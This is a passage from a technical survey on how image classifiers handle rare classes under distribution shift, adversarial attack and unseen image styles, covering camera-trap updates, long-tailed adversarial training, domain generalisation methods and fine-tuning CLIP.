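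To separate the effect of imbalance from that of change over time, Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on images from all of a camera's intervals at once and tested it on other images from the same intervals. The fine-tuned model still did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras. Change over time cannot explain these failures, so the likely cause is the small, imbalanced training sets.

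Combining two changes to training, balanced softmax and LoRA, improved results. Balanced softmax corrects for class frequencies. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains only small matrices added to them, so the model keeps more of what it learned in pretraining. In a test on 20 cameras with images from all intervals, each change alone improved on ordinary fine-tuning by less than one point, but using both produced a large gain. This suggests that both the decision boundary and the features needed protection.

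| Training on the 20 cameras | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original BioCLIP 2) | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, past intervals only | 53.2% |
| Balanced softmax and LoRA, past intervals only | 82.2% |
| Balanced softmax and LoRA, all intervals | 90.4% |

Jeon and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.2-point gap mainly to changes between intervals. But the model trained on all intervals also had more training images, including some from the same weeks as the test, so the gap doesn't measure shift alone.

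The study measured changes in species mix by summing the absolute change in each species' share from one interval to the next. The average was 0.77 at one camera, which means that about 39% of the images would have to change species to turn one interval's mix into the next. At another camera it was 0.12, or 6%. The study shows examples of changing vegetation, light and weather but gives no comparable number for them, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from new backgrounds and how much from species that were scarce or absent in earlier intervals.

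The main results leave out species with fewer than ten images in an interval and do not group the remaining species by number of images. The study shows that imbalance can ruin an update, but these results do not compare how fast accuracy falls on common and rare species as a site changes.

Updating less often does not reliably avoid the damage. At eight cameras with more than a year of images, Jeon and colleagues stopped the improved training at different points and tested the model on all later intervals. Stopping after the first quarter of the intervals gave 73.1%, below the original model's 76.2%, while stopping after three quarters gave 82.7%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the tests cover different intervals. Jeon and colleagues also tried to predict from unlabelled images whether the next update would help, but predictions based on the model's confidence or on a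 comparison of image features were little better than guessing.

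## Adversarial perturbations on long-tailed image data

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a particular classifier fail, unlike shifts such as night, snow or a new camera site. In image studies, researchers usually limit the change to 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random perturbation and calculates how changing each colour value would affect the loss. It moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any that have passed the limit to it, and repeats, typically 20 times in a test. AutoAttack combines several attacks and is less likely to overestimate a model's robustness. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is accuracy under attack.

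Adversarial training attacks the training images at every step and fits the network to the results. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \text{loss}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\epsilon$ limits how far any one value can change.

### Attacks and natural shifts

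An adversarial perturbation can be tiny and still work because all its pixel changes push the logit the same way. Suppose a linear classifier gives weights of equal size to all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image. Changing each value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the logit about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ times as far as changing each by $\epsilon$ in a random direction. Fog changes the pixels far more, but most of that change does not point towards a decision boundary.

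Robust accuracy therefore depends mainly on how close images lie to the nearest decision boundary. It is a poor measure of whether a network has learned to ignore snow or darkness. However, the limit on perturbation size is the same for every image and class, whereas the effect of fog varies.

### Natural error and boundary error

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, began the study of this problem on long-tailed data. They split the error under attack into two parts:

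$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the prediction. Boundary error is therefore the number of percentage points by which accuracy falls, and dividing it by clean accuracy gives the share of correct predictions lost.

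On long-tailed CIFAR-10, both clean and robust accuracy were lower on rare classes than on common ones. Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy, and Wu and colleagues found that most of this reduction was on rare classes. They then combined adversarial training with 14 methods for long-tailed data. The table shows accuracy over all classes for some of these methods.

| Added to adversarial training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Boundary error (AutoAttack) |
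|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.3% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 34.2% |
| Balanced softmax | 74.5% | 32.5% | 30.6% | 43.9% |
| Class-dependent temperatures | 73.1% | 30.1% | 28.6% | 44.5% |
| Resampling | 58.6% | 25.1% | 24.3% | 34.4% |
| Rescaling the last layer by class size | 73.8% | 39.1% | 28.2% | 45.6% |

Balanced softmax raised clean accuracy by 12.1 points but robust accuracy by only 2.4, so the share of clean accuracy lost under attack rose from 55% to 59%. Correcting the bias towards common classes can move an image to the right side of a decision boundary but still leave it very close to that boundary.

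The last row also contains a false gain, because rescaling seems to add almost 10 points of robust accuracy under PGD but adds none under AutoAttack. PGD relies on the softmax probabilities. If the logits are very large, the true class has a probability near 1 and the gradient almost vanishes, so the attack has no direction to follow. If they are very small, all classes have similar probabilities and the attack pushes every image of a class the same way. Results from PGD alone can therefore overstate robustness, and most published figures for rare classes use PGD.

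### A Gaussian model of adversarial training

*Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why adversarial training might harm rare classes. In its model, each input has $n$ independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ in the common class and $-\eta$ in the rare class. The common class is $r$ times as frequent as the rare one. An attacker can move each feature by up to $\epsilon$, which is less than $\eta$.

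The best linear classifier gives all features the same weight, with or without adversarial training. The problem thus reduces to the earlier example of two overlapping classes on a line, with means $\sqrt{n}\,\eta$ either side of the midpoint. An attack moves both classes $\sqrt{n}\,\epsilon$ towards each other. The rare class's error under attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right) \quad\text{after ordinary training,}$$

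$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)+\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon)}\right) \quad\text{after adversarial training.}$$

Both errors rise with the imbalance ratio $r$. The formulas differ only in the last denominator, which is smaller after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore increases the rare class's error under attack whenever $r$ exceeds 1.

With 100 features, $\eta = 0.2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and an imbalance ratio of 100, each class mean is 2 from the midpoint, as in the earlier example, and the attack reduces that distance to 1. Ordinary training puts the boundary 1.15 from the midpoint, on the rare class's side, and adversarial training puts it 2.30 from the midpoint on the same side.

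| Training | Common, clean | Common, attacked | Rare, clean | Rare, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 98.4% | 80.2% | 44.0% |
| Adversarial | almost 100% | almost 100% | 38.1% | 9.6% |

Adversarial training lowers the overall error under attack from 2.1% to 0.9%. Attacked inputs carry less information about their class, so the classifier makes fewer errors by relying more on class frequency. This hurts the rare class, which now loses 75% of its clean accuracy under attack, up from 45%. The loss shrinks in absolute terms, from 36 points to 29, only because the rare class's clean accuracy is also lower.

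The two classifiers differ only in their boundary. Logit adjustment would move the boundary back to the midpoint in both, giving each class a robust accuracy of 84.1%. The theorem describes boundary bias, which adversarial attacks worsen, but does not cover any effect of poor features or overfitting.

### The check at 2/255

Cho and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at several imbalance ratios, using PGD attacks with a limit of 2/255. Over all classes combined, the adversarially trained networks were much more robust than the ordinary ones. On the rare class, the ordinary networks did better, as predicted. They plot these results but don't give numbers in the text.

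The perturbation limit is a quarter of the usual size. A stronger attack would probably reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to almost nothing in every class, so the reversal may occur only under weak attacks. The rare group also contains only one class, truck.

Their results at 8/255 also test the mechanism. With an imbalance ratio of 50, adversarial training alone gave 12.7% clean and 1.0% robust accuracy on trucks. Adding balanced softmax, which corrects for class frequency, raised these to 63.2% and 22.0%. This large gain is consistent with boundary bias being a major cause. Robust accuracy on trucks was still below the 37.4% average for the other nine classes.

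Overfitting explains some of what remains. The balanced-softmax network's robust accuracy on trucks fell from 22.0% in the best version saved during training to 8.7% in the last, while its robust accuracy over all classes fell from 35.9% to 29.4%. Its clean accuracy on trucks also fell, by 13 points.

### Three recent methods

For their self-distillation method, Cho and colleagues build a balanced training set by repeating images from rare classes and leaving out some from common ones. They adversarially train one network on this set, then train a second on the full data with balanced softmax. An extra loss term makes the second network's outputs on attacked images resemble the first network's outputs on clean ones.

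*TAET* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains normally for 40 epochs before starting adversarial training. Its loss then weights classes equally and penalises differences between their average losses, so it can help any class that is doing badly, whatever its size.

*Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RobustLT, which uses larger perturbations for rarer classes during training. On CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 50, its formula allows perturbations of about 5.6/255 for the largest class and 12.9/255 for the smallest. Strongly perturbed rare examples lie closer to the decision boundary, so training pushes the boundary away from them. In the Gaussian example, unequal perturbations could bring the boundary all the way back to the midpoint only for imbalance ratios up to 7.4, because beyond that the classes overlap too much. RobustLT also gradually increases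 all perturbations over much of training.

The next table compares the three methods on long-tailed CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy before each arrow and accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after it. The rare group is the smallest class for self-distillation, the smallest five for TAET and the smallest eight for RobustLT. The figures for larger classes are derived from the published averages.

| Imbalance ratio, rare group | Adversarial training with | Larger classes | Rare classes | Points lost (larger, rare) | Share lost (larger, rare) |
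|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, smallest class | no correction | 57.2% → 32.4% | 12.7% → 1.0% | 24.7, 11.7 | 43%, 92% |
| 50, smallest class | balanced softmax | 69.0% → 37.4% | 63.2% → 22.0% | 31.6, 41.2 | 46%, 65% |
| 50, smallest class | self-distillation | 70.5% → 39.1% | 73.8% → 36.9% | 31.4, 36.9 | 45%, 50% |
| 10, smallest five | no correction | 78.9% → 35.6% | 59.1% → 15.7% | 43.3, 43.4 | 55%, 73% |
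| 10, smallest five | balanced softmax | 76.1% → 31.2% | 69.4% → 22.5% | 44.9, 46.9 | 59%, 68% |
| 10, smallest five | TAET | 76.3% → 39.4% | 73.0% → 30.9% | 36.9, 42.1 | 48%, 58% |
| 50, smallest eight | balanced softmax | 95.5% → 75.5% | 72.5% → 28.6% | 20.0, 43.9 | 21%, 61% |
| 50, smallest eight | balanced softmax and RobustLT | 92.7% → 66.6% | 73.8% → 36.0% | 26.1, 37.9 | 28%, 51% |

Rare classes lost a larger share of their clean accuracy in every row. Whether they also lost more percentage points depended on the training method. Without a correction, trucks lost fewer points than the other classes because their clean accuracy was already so low (the floor effect). Rare classes lost more points once a correction had raised their clean accuracy. These are total losses at one perturbation size, so they do not show how quickly each class declined as the attack grew stronger.

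All three methods improved robust accuracy on rare classes, but some of the improvement came from trading away accuracy on common ones. RobustLT raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points on the eight smallest classes and lowered it by about 9 points on the two largest. Averaged over all classes, TAET outperformed balanced softmax by 8.3 points under PGD and 5.3 under AutoAttack, so part of its apparent advantage under PGD may be due to PGD being the weaker attack.

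Wang and colleagues also seem to have used a long-tailed test set, with 1,000 images of the largest class and 100 of the smallest, trucks. Every accuracy they report for trucks is a whole percentage, and their other figures also fit a test set of this shape. With only 100 truck images, TAET's 27% robust accuracy on trucks would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 36%, which includes the 19% for balanced softmax.

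Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, attribute the problem to attacks during training that push the feature vectors of rare examples into regions where real images of the class never lie. They argue that training the network to defend these regions is wasted effort. Their method penalises perturbations that move a feature vector far from its class, and it spaces the last layer's weight vectors at equal angles.

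On long-tailed CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 100, this method raised rare-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.2% with adversarial training alone to 20.0%. The average over all classes rose from 15.6% to 27.4%. Rare-class accuracy was about 72% of the average before and 73% after, so it rose roughly in proportion to the average. Average clean accuracy rose from 39.8% to 51.8%, but Xian and colleagues do not report clean accuracy on rare classes, so we don't know how much accuracy those classes lose under attack. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because two of their tables give different robust accuracies over all test images for the same setting, 34.6% and 31.5%.

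### Cases where rare classes lost no more

The pattern is weaker on datasets with more classes. Cho and colleagues also used Tiny-ImageNet, with an imbalance ratio of 10. With balanced softmax, accuracy on the 20 smallest classes fell from 30.8% to 13.0%, while the average over all 200 classes fell from 38.4% to 15.4%. The small classes lost fewer points (17.8 against 23.0) and a slightly smaller share of their accuracy (58% against 60%).

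In CIFAR-100 results from Zhang and colleagues, the imbalance ratio affected whether common or rare classes lost a larger share of their clean accuracy. At a ratio of 5 with balanced softmax, the 20 largest classes lost 58% of their clean accuracy and the other 80 lost 56%. At a ratio of 50, the 20 largest lost 57% and the other 80 lost 61%. The common classes lost more percentage points of accuracy at both ratios.

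### When adversarial training does not widen the gap

The Gaussian theorem assumes that all features are equally useful and equally easy to attack. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, analyse a more general Gaussian model. They find that adversarial training rotates the decision boundary, which lowers clean accuracy on both classes. When the data is imbalanced, it also moves the boundary towards the rare class, which widens the accuracy gap between the classes.

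One of their examples has 4 strong features with means of ±1 and 48 weak ones with means of ±0.5, an imbalance ratio of 7.4 and perturbations of up to 0.75. An attack can flip the sign of the weak features' means, so adversarial training leaves those features unused. Clean accuracy on the rare class falls from over 99.9% to 50%, while the common class stays above 99.9%.

We can calculate accuracy under attack for this example, though Hu and colleagues do not study it. Switching from ordinary to adversarial training raises it from 15.9% to 99.4% on the common class but leaves it at 6.7% on the rare class. If the imbalance ratio is 2.7 instead, the switch raises rare-class accuracy under attack from 8.5% to 30.9%. The benefit of giving up fragile features can therefore outweigh the harm from the worse boundary, so the reversal that Cho and colleagues proved does not always occur.

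Hu and colleagues show that imbalance has a very different effect when the data follow heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common (the Cauchy distribution, for example).

As an example, suppose that two classes with a single feature are centred at −2 and +2 with a scale of 1, the imbalance ratio is 2, and the attacker can move an input by 0.5. Adversarial training widens the gap in clean accuracy between the two classes from 1.9 points to 2.6 if the distributions are normal, but narrows it from 5.7 points to 4.9 if they are Cauchy.

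The boundary lies where the evidence for the rare class starts to outweigh its lower frequency. When two Cauchy-distributed classes are far apart, only their flat tails lie between them, so the evidence changes slowly there. An attack that pulls the classes together makes the evidence change faster near the midpoint, so the boundary lies closer to it. With normal distributions, pulling the classes together always makes the evidence change more slowly.

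At a ratio of 100, the best Cauchy classifier labels every input common even without an attack, because no value of the feature is more than 18 times as likely in the rare class as in the common one. The accuracy gap between the classes is already 100 points, so adversarial training can't widen it, though it can widen smaller gaps. At a ratio of 5, the ordinary classifier is right on 75% of rare inputs, but adversarial training with a perturbation of 1 is enough to make the classifier label everything common.

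It is unclear which case is closer to real images. Lyu and colleagues found roughly normal logits on new inputs in their data, but their classifiers were not adversarially trained.

### Difficult classes and small classes

Like the corruptions described earlier, attacks harm some classes more than others even when the training data is balanced. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, cats were much more vulnerable to attacks than the other classes in the balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, and adversarial training increased the differences between classes. The ranking of classes by clean accuracy was very similar across network designs and training settings. This suggests the difficulty comes from the images, perhaps because cats look so much like dogs.

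The cat class remains weak in long-tailed training even when it has far more images than the truck class, about 2,300 compared with 500 at an imbalance ratio of 10. Wang and colleagues found that cats were among the weakest classes with balanced softmax, along with horses, ships and trucks.

Class difficulty probably inflates the contrast in the RobustLT results on CIFAR-10, where the two largest classes are airplane and automobile and the eight smaller ones include cat and dog. On CIFAR-100, where each group averages over many classes, the groups differed by only a few percentage points.

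Comparing the same classes at different imbalance ratios reduces this problem. When Zhang and colleagues used balanced softmax on CIFAR-10, raising the ratio from 10 to 100 increased the share of accuracy lost by the eight smaller classes from 51% to 63%. The share lost by the two largest rose only from 23% to 26%. Class difficulty alone can't explain that change, because the classes were the same, but the higher ratio also left fewer training images in total.

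Cho and colleagues made a balanced training set from long-tailed CIFAR-100. After adversarial training on this set, a model's accuracy under attack was 14.1% on the ten originally smallest classes, down from 34.6% on clean images. Its average accuracy over all classes fell from 35.7% to 14.9%. Both figures fell by about 21 points, or just under 60% of clean accuracy, which suggests that the ten classes were not unusually difficult. They still had far fewer distinct images than the largest classes, so equal class frequencies seem to have mattered more here than the number of distinct images.

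In the CIFAR-10 experiments on self-distillation, TAET and RobustLT, the same classes were always the rare ones. Randomly reassigning the class sizes, as Zhou and colleagues did with Japanese characters, would more fully separate the effect of a class's size from the effect of its difficulty.

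## Rare classes in unseen image styles

Training images often come from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and a class that is rare in one source may be common in another. A network trained on few photographs of horses but many cartoons of them might still learn to recognise photographed horses. The cartoons would supply the variety that the photographs lack, whereas the experiments with rotated characters tested whether other classes could supply it.

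*On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (Yang, Wang and Katabi, 2022) studies two tasks with data of this kind. In multi-domain long-tailed recognition, the test images come from the same sources as the training images, while in imbalanced domain generalisation they come from a source the network has never seen, such as paintings.

### Counting images by class and source

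Yang and colleagues count training images for each combination of class and source, such as horses in cartoons. They adapted five image collections. PACS has seven classes in art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. OfficeHome has 65 classes in four sources, and DomainNet has 345 in six. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and TerraIncognita has ten classes from four camera-trap sites.

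The test sets were balanced, but the remaining images, used for training, were spread very unevenly across pairs. In TerraIncognita, the largest pair had 4,455 training images and some pairs had none. A pair generally counts as common if it has more than 100 training images and as rare if it has fewer than 20, although the limits differ slightly for two of the datasets.

### Measuring whether features carry over

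To measure how close one pair is to another, Yang and colleagues take the average distance from the feature vectors of the first pair to the mean feature vector of the second. They then average these distances over three groups:

- $\alpha$: the same class in different sources
- $\beta$: different classes in the same source
- $\gamma$: different classes in different sources

Features carry over well when $\alpha$ is small and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are large, so the score is $\beta + \gamma - \alpha$. In experiments with digits, this score correlated strongly with test accuracy across networks trained with different settings. The score has no fixed scale, because doubling every feature doubles it without improving the classifier.

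The digits came from two sources: handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and photographs of house numbers. With balanced training data, accuracy was 90.5%. When both sources had the same long tail, the network still placed matching digits from the two sources near each other, especially the common ones. When different digits were common in each source, the features of the two sources separated and accuracy was the lowest of the three cases.

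Yang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Suppose both sources have an imbalance ratio of 100, but 0 is the most common digit and 9 the rarest in one source, and the reverse is true in the other. The odds of 0 against 9 then differ by a factor of 10,000 between the sources, so the network can lower its training loss by learning to tell them apart. On an unseen source, it might favour the digits that are common in whichever training source the image resembles.

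In this example, every digit would have at least about 200 training images across the two sources. If the same digits were rare in both, the rarest would have only 20. But a larger total does not guarantee better accuracy if the network fails to connect the two sources.

Yang and colleagues also found feature deviation like that seen in long-tailed CIFAR-10. When a digit was rare in one source, its test features from that source lay far from its training features from the same source and closer to its training features from the other source, where it was common. Part of this difference may be noise, because they do not report comparing equal numbers of images.

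### A loss that encourages transfer

Their method, balanced domain-class distribution alignment (BoDA), adds a loss that pulls each image towards the average features of its class in other sources and away from those of other classes. For an image of class $c$ from source $s$, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{s' \ne s}\ln\frac{e^{-a_{s',c}D_{s',c}}}{\sum_{(s'',k)\ne(s,c)}e^{-a_{s'',k}D_{s'',k}}},
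\qquad a_{s',k}=\frac{1}{N_{s,c}}\left(\frac{N_{s',k}}{N_{s,c}}\right)^{\nu}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of sources, $D_{s',k}$ is the distance to the average features of class $k$ in source $s'$, and $N$ is the number of training images in a pair. The factor $1/N_{s,c}$ prevents common pairs from dominating the loss. The ratio in brackets makes rare pairs move towards common ones, whose averages are more reliable, and $\nu$ sets the strength of this effect.

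Suppose there are 10 photographs and 500 sketches of horses, and $\nu = 1$. The weight $a$ is then 5 for pulling a photograph towards the sketches, but only 0.00004 for pulling a sketch towards the photographs. Setting $\nu = 0$ removes the size ratio. BoDA's average accuracy across the five datasets was 80.1% with $\nu = 1$ and 78.9% with $\nu = 0$.

### Accuracy on familiar sources

The next table compares ordinary training with two methods that retrain the last layer on class-balanced batches. One, cRT, uses features from ordinary training, and the other uses features from BoDA. "Absent" means a class had no training images in the source being tested but had some in other sources.

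| Dataset | Training | Common | Medium | Rare | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | Ordinary | 87.8% | 81.0% | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| OfficeHome | cRT | 87.7% | 81.8% | 64.0% | 65.0% |
| OfficeHome | BoDA | 87.1% | 83.9% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| TerraIncognita | Ordinary | 85.6% | 69.6% | 66.1% | 14.4% |
| TerraIncognita | cRT | 89.7% | 90.4% | 83.9% | 12.9% |
| TerraIncognita | BoDA | 89.2% | 92.5% | 88.3% | 21.3% |
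| DomainNet | Ordinary | 66.0% | 56.1% | 35.9% | 27.6% |
| DomainNet | cRT | 66.8% | 61.6% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| DomainNet | BoDA | 67.0% | 62.7% | 46.0% | 32.2% |

On TerraIncognita and DomainNet, retraining the last layer accounts for most of the improvement on rare pairs, so biased decision boundaries were a large part of the problem. BoDA's features help more when a class is absent from a source and the network has to rely entirely on other sources for that class.

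Accuracy on the absent pairs also shows how much the network can learn about a class from other training images. On DomainNet, the ordinary network classified 27.6% of images from these pairs correctly, compared with 0.3% for guessing among 345 classes. On TerraIncognita, it classified only 14.4% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The network may have learned which animals to expect at each camera site, making it hard to recognise an animal missing from that site's training images.

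PACS is an exception to the usual pattern. Its smallest pair has five training images, yet ordinary training reached 98.0% on rare pairs and 97.1% on common ones. Pretraining and images from the other sources probably helped. The published figures for rare pairs are consistent with a group of only 50 test images, so the one-point difference means little.

Differences between sources may also affect these comparisons. On DomainNet, ordinary training reached 72.1% accuracy on photographs but 29.4% on infographics. If infographics have a larger share of rare pairs, some of the low accuracy on rare pairs comes from the source rather than from the number of training images.

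### Accuracy on unseen sources

Yang and colleagues then left one source at a time out of training and tested on it. Averaged over the five datasets, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training and 65.5% with BoDA. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, the most imbalanced dataset, where accuracy rose from 46.1% to 50.2%.

These results are reported only as averages over all classes, so they do not show whether rare classes lost more accuracy than common ones. The overall loss is also hard to measure, because the familiar test sets are balanced while the unseen ones keep their natural class frequencies. The change in accuracy therefore partly reflects a different mix of classes. With ordinary training, accuracy on PACS fell from 97.1% on familiar sources to 85.5% on unseen ones, but on VLCS it rose from 76.3% to 77.5%.

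### Photographs turned into paintings

In *Tackling Long-Tailed Category Distribution Under Domain Shifts*, Gu, Guo and colleagues (2022) controlled the change in style more closely by creating it themselves. They took two sets of photographs and assigned each image one of five styles. One style was the original photograph, and style-transfer programs produced the other four, which imitate Van Gogh, Japanese ukiyo-e prints and two animation directors.

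AWA2-LTS has 50 animal classes and ImageNet-LTS has 1,000. Gu and colleagues removed some of the less common classes from certain training styles, because a rare class in real data may come from only one or two sources. Before these removals, each AWA2-LTS class had 20 to 1,565 training images. The test sets are balanced and include every class in every style.

Their method has three main parts:

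- **A loss calibrated for each source.** This works like balanced softmax but uses the class frequencies within each style. A class absent from a style drops out of the loss for that style's images, so the network does not learn to rule it out there.
- **Alignment with text.** The network matches image features to numerical representations of class names or descriptions. Since the text for "horse" is the same in every style, it gives the different styles a common reference point.
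- **Borrowed variation.** The method estimates how a rare class's features vary by using the classes with the most similar text, giving larger classes more weight. Antelope, for example, could borrow from deer. The loss then approximates training on features with this added variation.

Training also simulates the shift. Each step trains the network on some of the training styles, and the update accounts for how well the network would then perform on the others.

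The next table gives accuracy on the unseen style, averaged over five experiments that each leave a different style out of training. Balanced softmax and cRT address only imbalance, while Epi-FCR and MixStyle address only shift.

| Method | AWA2-LTS | ImageNet-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.6% | 14.7% |
| Balanced softmax | 30.3% | 16.1% |
| cRT | 29.1% | 15.7% |
| Epi-FCR | 28.3% | 14.6% |
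| MixStyle | 30.6% | 13.3% |
| Gu and colleagues | 35.7% | 17.5% |

All the accuracies are low, partly because the networks are small and started from random weights. On AWA2-LTS, the calibrated loss alone reached 30.6%, and adding rehearsal raised this to 34.3%. Adding text alignment and borrowed variation together gave only another 1.4 points. Adding borrowed variation to the calibrated loss without text alignment lowered accuracy to 26.2%, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the method wrongly treating differences in style as variation within a class.

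Their published averages imply that, on AWA2-LTS, accuracy fell from about 33% on familiar styles to 27% on the unseen one with ordinary training, and from about 44% to 36% with their method. Both drops are nearly a fifth of the accuracy on familiar styles. The method therefore helped mainly by raising accuracy on all styles, not by reducing the share of accuracy lost under shift.

These averages count every class equally, but Gu and colleagues do not report common and rare classes separately. Their results therefore show that final accuracy is low on long-tailed data, but not whether it fell more for rare classes. Reducing the imbalance alone did not improve accuracy. When they lowered the imbalance ratio from 78 to 10 by removing images of common classes, accuracy on unseen styles with ordinary training fell from 26.6% to 13.9%.

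### Results from 2026

*Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (Cao, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports accuracy on unseen sources by class size. Its method, NDCL, relies on negatives (images of other classes), which are plentiful even for a rare class. It pushes the network's predictions for different classes apart, especially where they are similar, and aligns each class's average prediction across sources. The next table covers the paper's mildest form of imbalance.

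| Dataset | Training | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Ordinary | 73.6% | 66.0% | 58.6% |
| VLCS | Balanced softmax | 69.9% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| VLCS | BoDA | 76.8% | 62.3% | 62.8% |
| VLCS | NDCL | 77.8% | 66.0% | 61.9% |
| PACS | Ordinary | 83.9% | 86.2% | 71.5% |
| PACS | Balanced softmax | 80.8% | 87.6% | 81.8% |
| PACS | BoDA | 85.6% | 84.1% | 70.8% |
| PACS | NDCL | 86.5% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

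NDCL had the highest overall accuracy on both datasets, at 78.0% and 85.7%. Balanced softmax, a simple correction for class frequency, did best on rare classes. It raised their accuracy on unseen sources by about 10 points over ordinary training, but lowered accuracy on common classes by 3 to 4 points. The main results do not include accuracy on familiar sources, so they also don't show how much accuracy fell on unseen ones.

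Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* that their method, RC-Align, outperforms earlier ones on both familiar and unseen sources. It combines rehearsal on left-out sources with the alignment loss that BoDA builds on. Their theoretical upper bound on the error for a new source is the error on the training sources plus a term for changed class frequencies and a term for changed features.

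They also prove that the changed-features term is no larger than a sum that includes the alignment loss and the diameter of the feature space. The diameter alone is at least as large as the changed-features term, so the inequality would hold whatever the alignment loss was. It therefore does not explain why lowering that loss should help.

Missing labels make the problem harder. *Information Maximization for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Domain Generalization* (2026) finds that current methods struggle when the data are long-tailed and only some of the training images have labels. Adding the paper's proposed technique, IMaX, to these methods consistently improved their performance.

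### Where a rare class's images come from

Two of Cao, Liu and Chen's experiments on OfficeHome suggest that the distribution of a class across sources affects how accurately it is classified. In one, every source had a similar long tail, so the same classes were rare everywhere. In the other, the tails differed between sources. With ordinary training, accuracy on rare classes in unseen sources was 25.4% in the first experiment and 42.9% in the second, while accuracy on common classes was 74.9% and 68.9%.

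This is consistent with rare classes benefiting from images in sources where they are more common. However, the groups may contain different classes and numbers of images in the two experiments. Cao, Liu and Chen attribute the difference to weaker competition between classes when the sources have different rare classes. Having different rare classes in each source lowered accuracy in Yang and colleagues' digits experiment, where the network represented images from each source separately.

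Classes with many training images can also do poorly in unseen sources. On VLCS with different tails, NDCL reached only 38.5% accuracy on common classes in unseen sources, compared with 70.7% on rare ones. That experiment also made some sources much larger than others, so a common class may have had many images but little variety. VLCS has only five classes, so differences in their difficulty could also explain the result.

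A more direct test would keep the number of images in a class fixed and vary how many sources they come from. For example, one network could train on 60 photographs of horses and another on 20 photographs, 20 cartoons and 20 sketches. Testing both networks on photographs and paintings would show whether variety in the training images reduces the accuracy lost under shift.

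## Fine-tuning CLIP on long-tailed data

A network that trains on only five photographs of a class may recognize the class better if it has already learned about it from other data. Researchers therefore often start from CLIP, which OpenAI pretrained on about 400 million captioned images from the web. This greatly improves accuracy on rare classes, but fine-tuning on long-tailed data can undo much of the improvement.

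### Three ways to adapt CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and captions into vectors of the same length. Pretraining moves each image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images without further training (zero-shot). A researcher writes a caption such as "a photo of a cat" for each class, and CLIP picks the class whose caption vector is closest in direction to the image's vector.

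The caption vectors work like the weights of a last layer, so they can also serve as its starting point for fine-tuning. There are three main ways to continue:

- **Last-layer training** keeps the image encoder fixed, so the features do not change.
- **Full fine-tuning** changes every weight in the image encoder, about 86 million in the version used here.
- **Lightweight fine-tuning** keeps nearly all the original weights fixed and trains a small number of weights, usually new ones.

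*LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) mainly uses AdaptFormer, which adds a small module to each of the encoder's 12 blocks. Each module compresses 768 numbers to 32, expands them back to 768 and adds the result to the block's output. The 12 modules together have 0.62 million weights, less than 1% of the encoder's total.

### Accuracy on ImageNet-LT

Shi, Wei and Li compared these methods on ImageNet-LT, which has 115,800 training images and between 5 and 1,280 images per class. They started all the fine-tuned models from caption vectors and trained them with logit adjustment, which corrects for class frequency.

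| Method | Common | Medium | Rare | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.0% | 67.3% | 67.2% | 67.9% |
| Last layer only | 77.9% | 73.8% | 67.7% | 74.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.3% | 72.8% | 51.9% | 73.2% |
| Lightweight (AdaptFormer) | 81.0% | 77.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |

Full fine-tuning was the most accurate method on common classes but by far the least accurate on rare ones, where it left CLIP 15 points less accurate than before fine-tuning. Lightweight fine-tuning was almost as accurate as full fine-tuning on common classes and 21.5 points more accurate on rare ones.

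The design of the lightweight method mattered little. Five designs reached between 71.4% and 73.9% accuracy on rare classes, and training a small, arbitrary selection of existing weights gave 72.5%.

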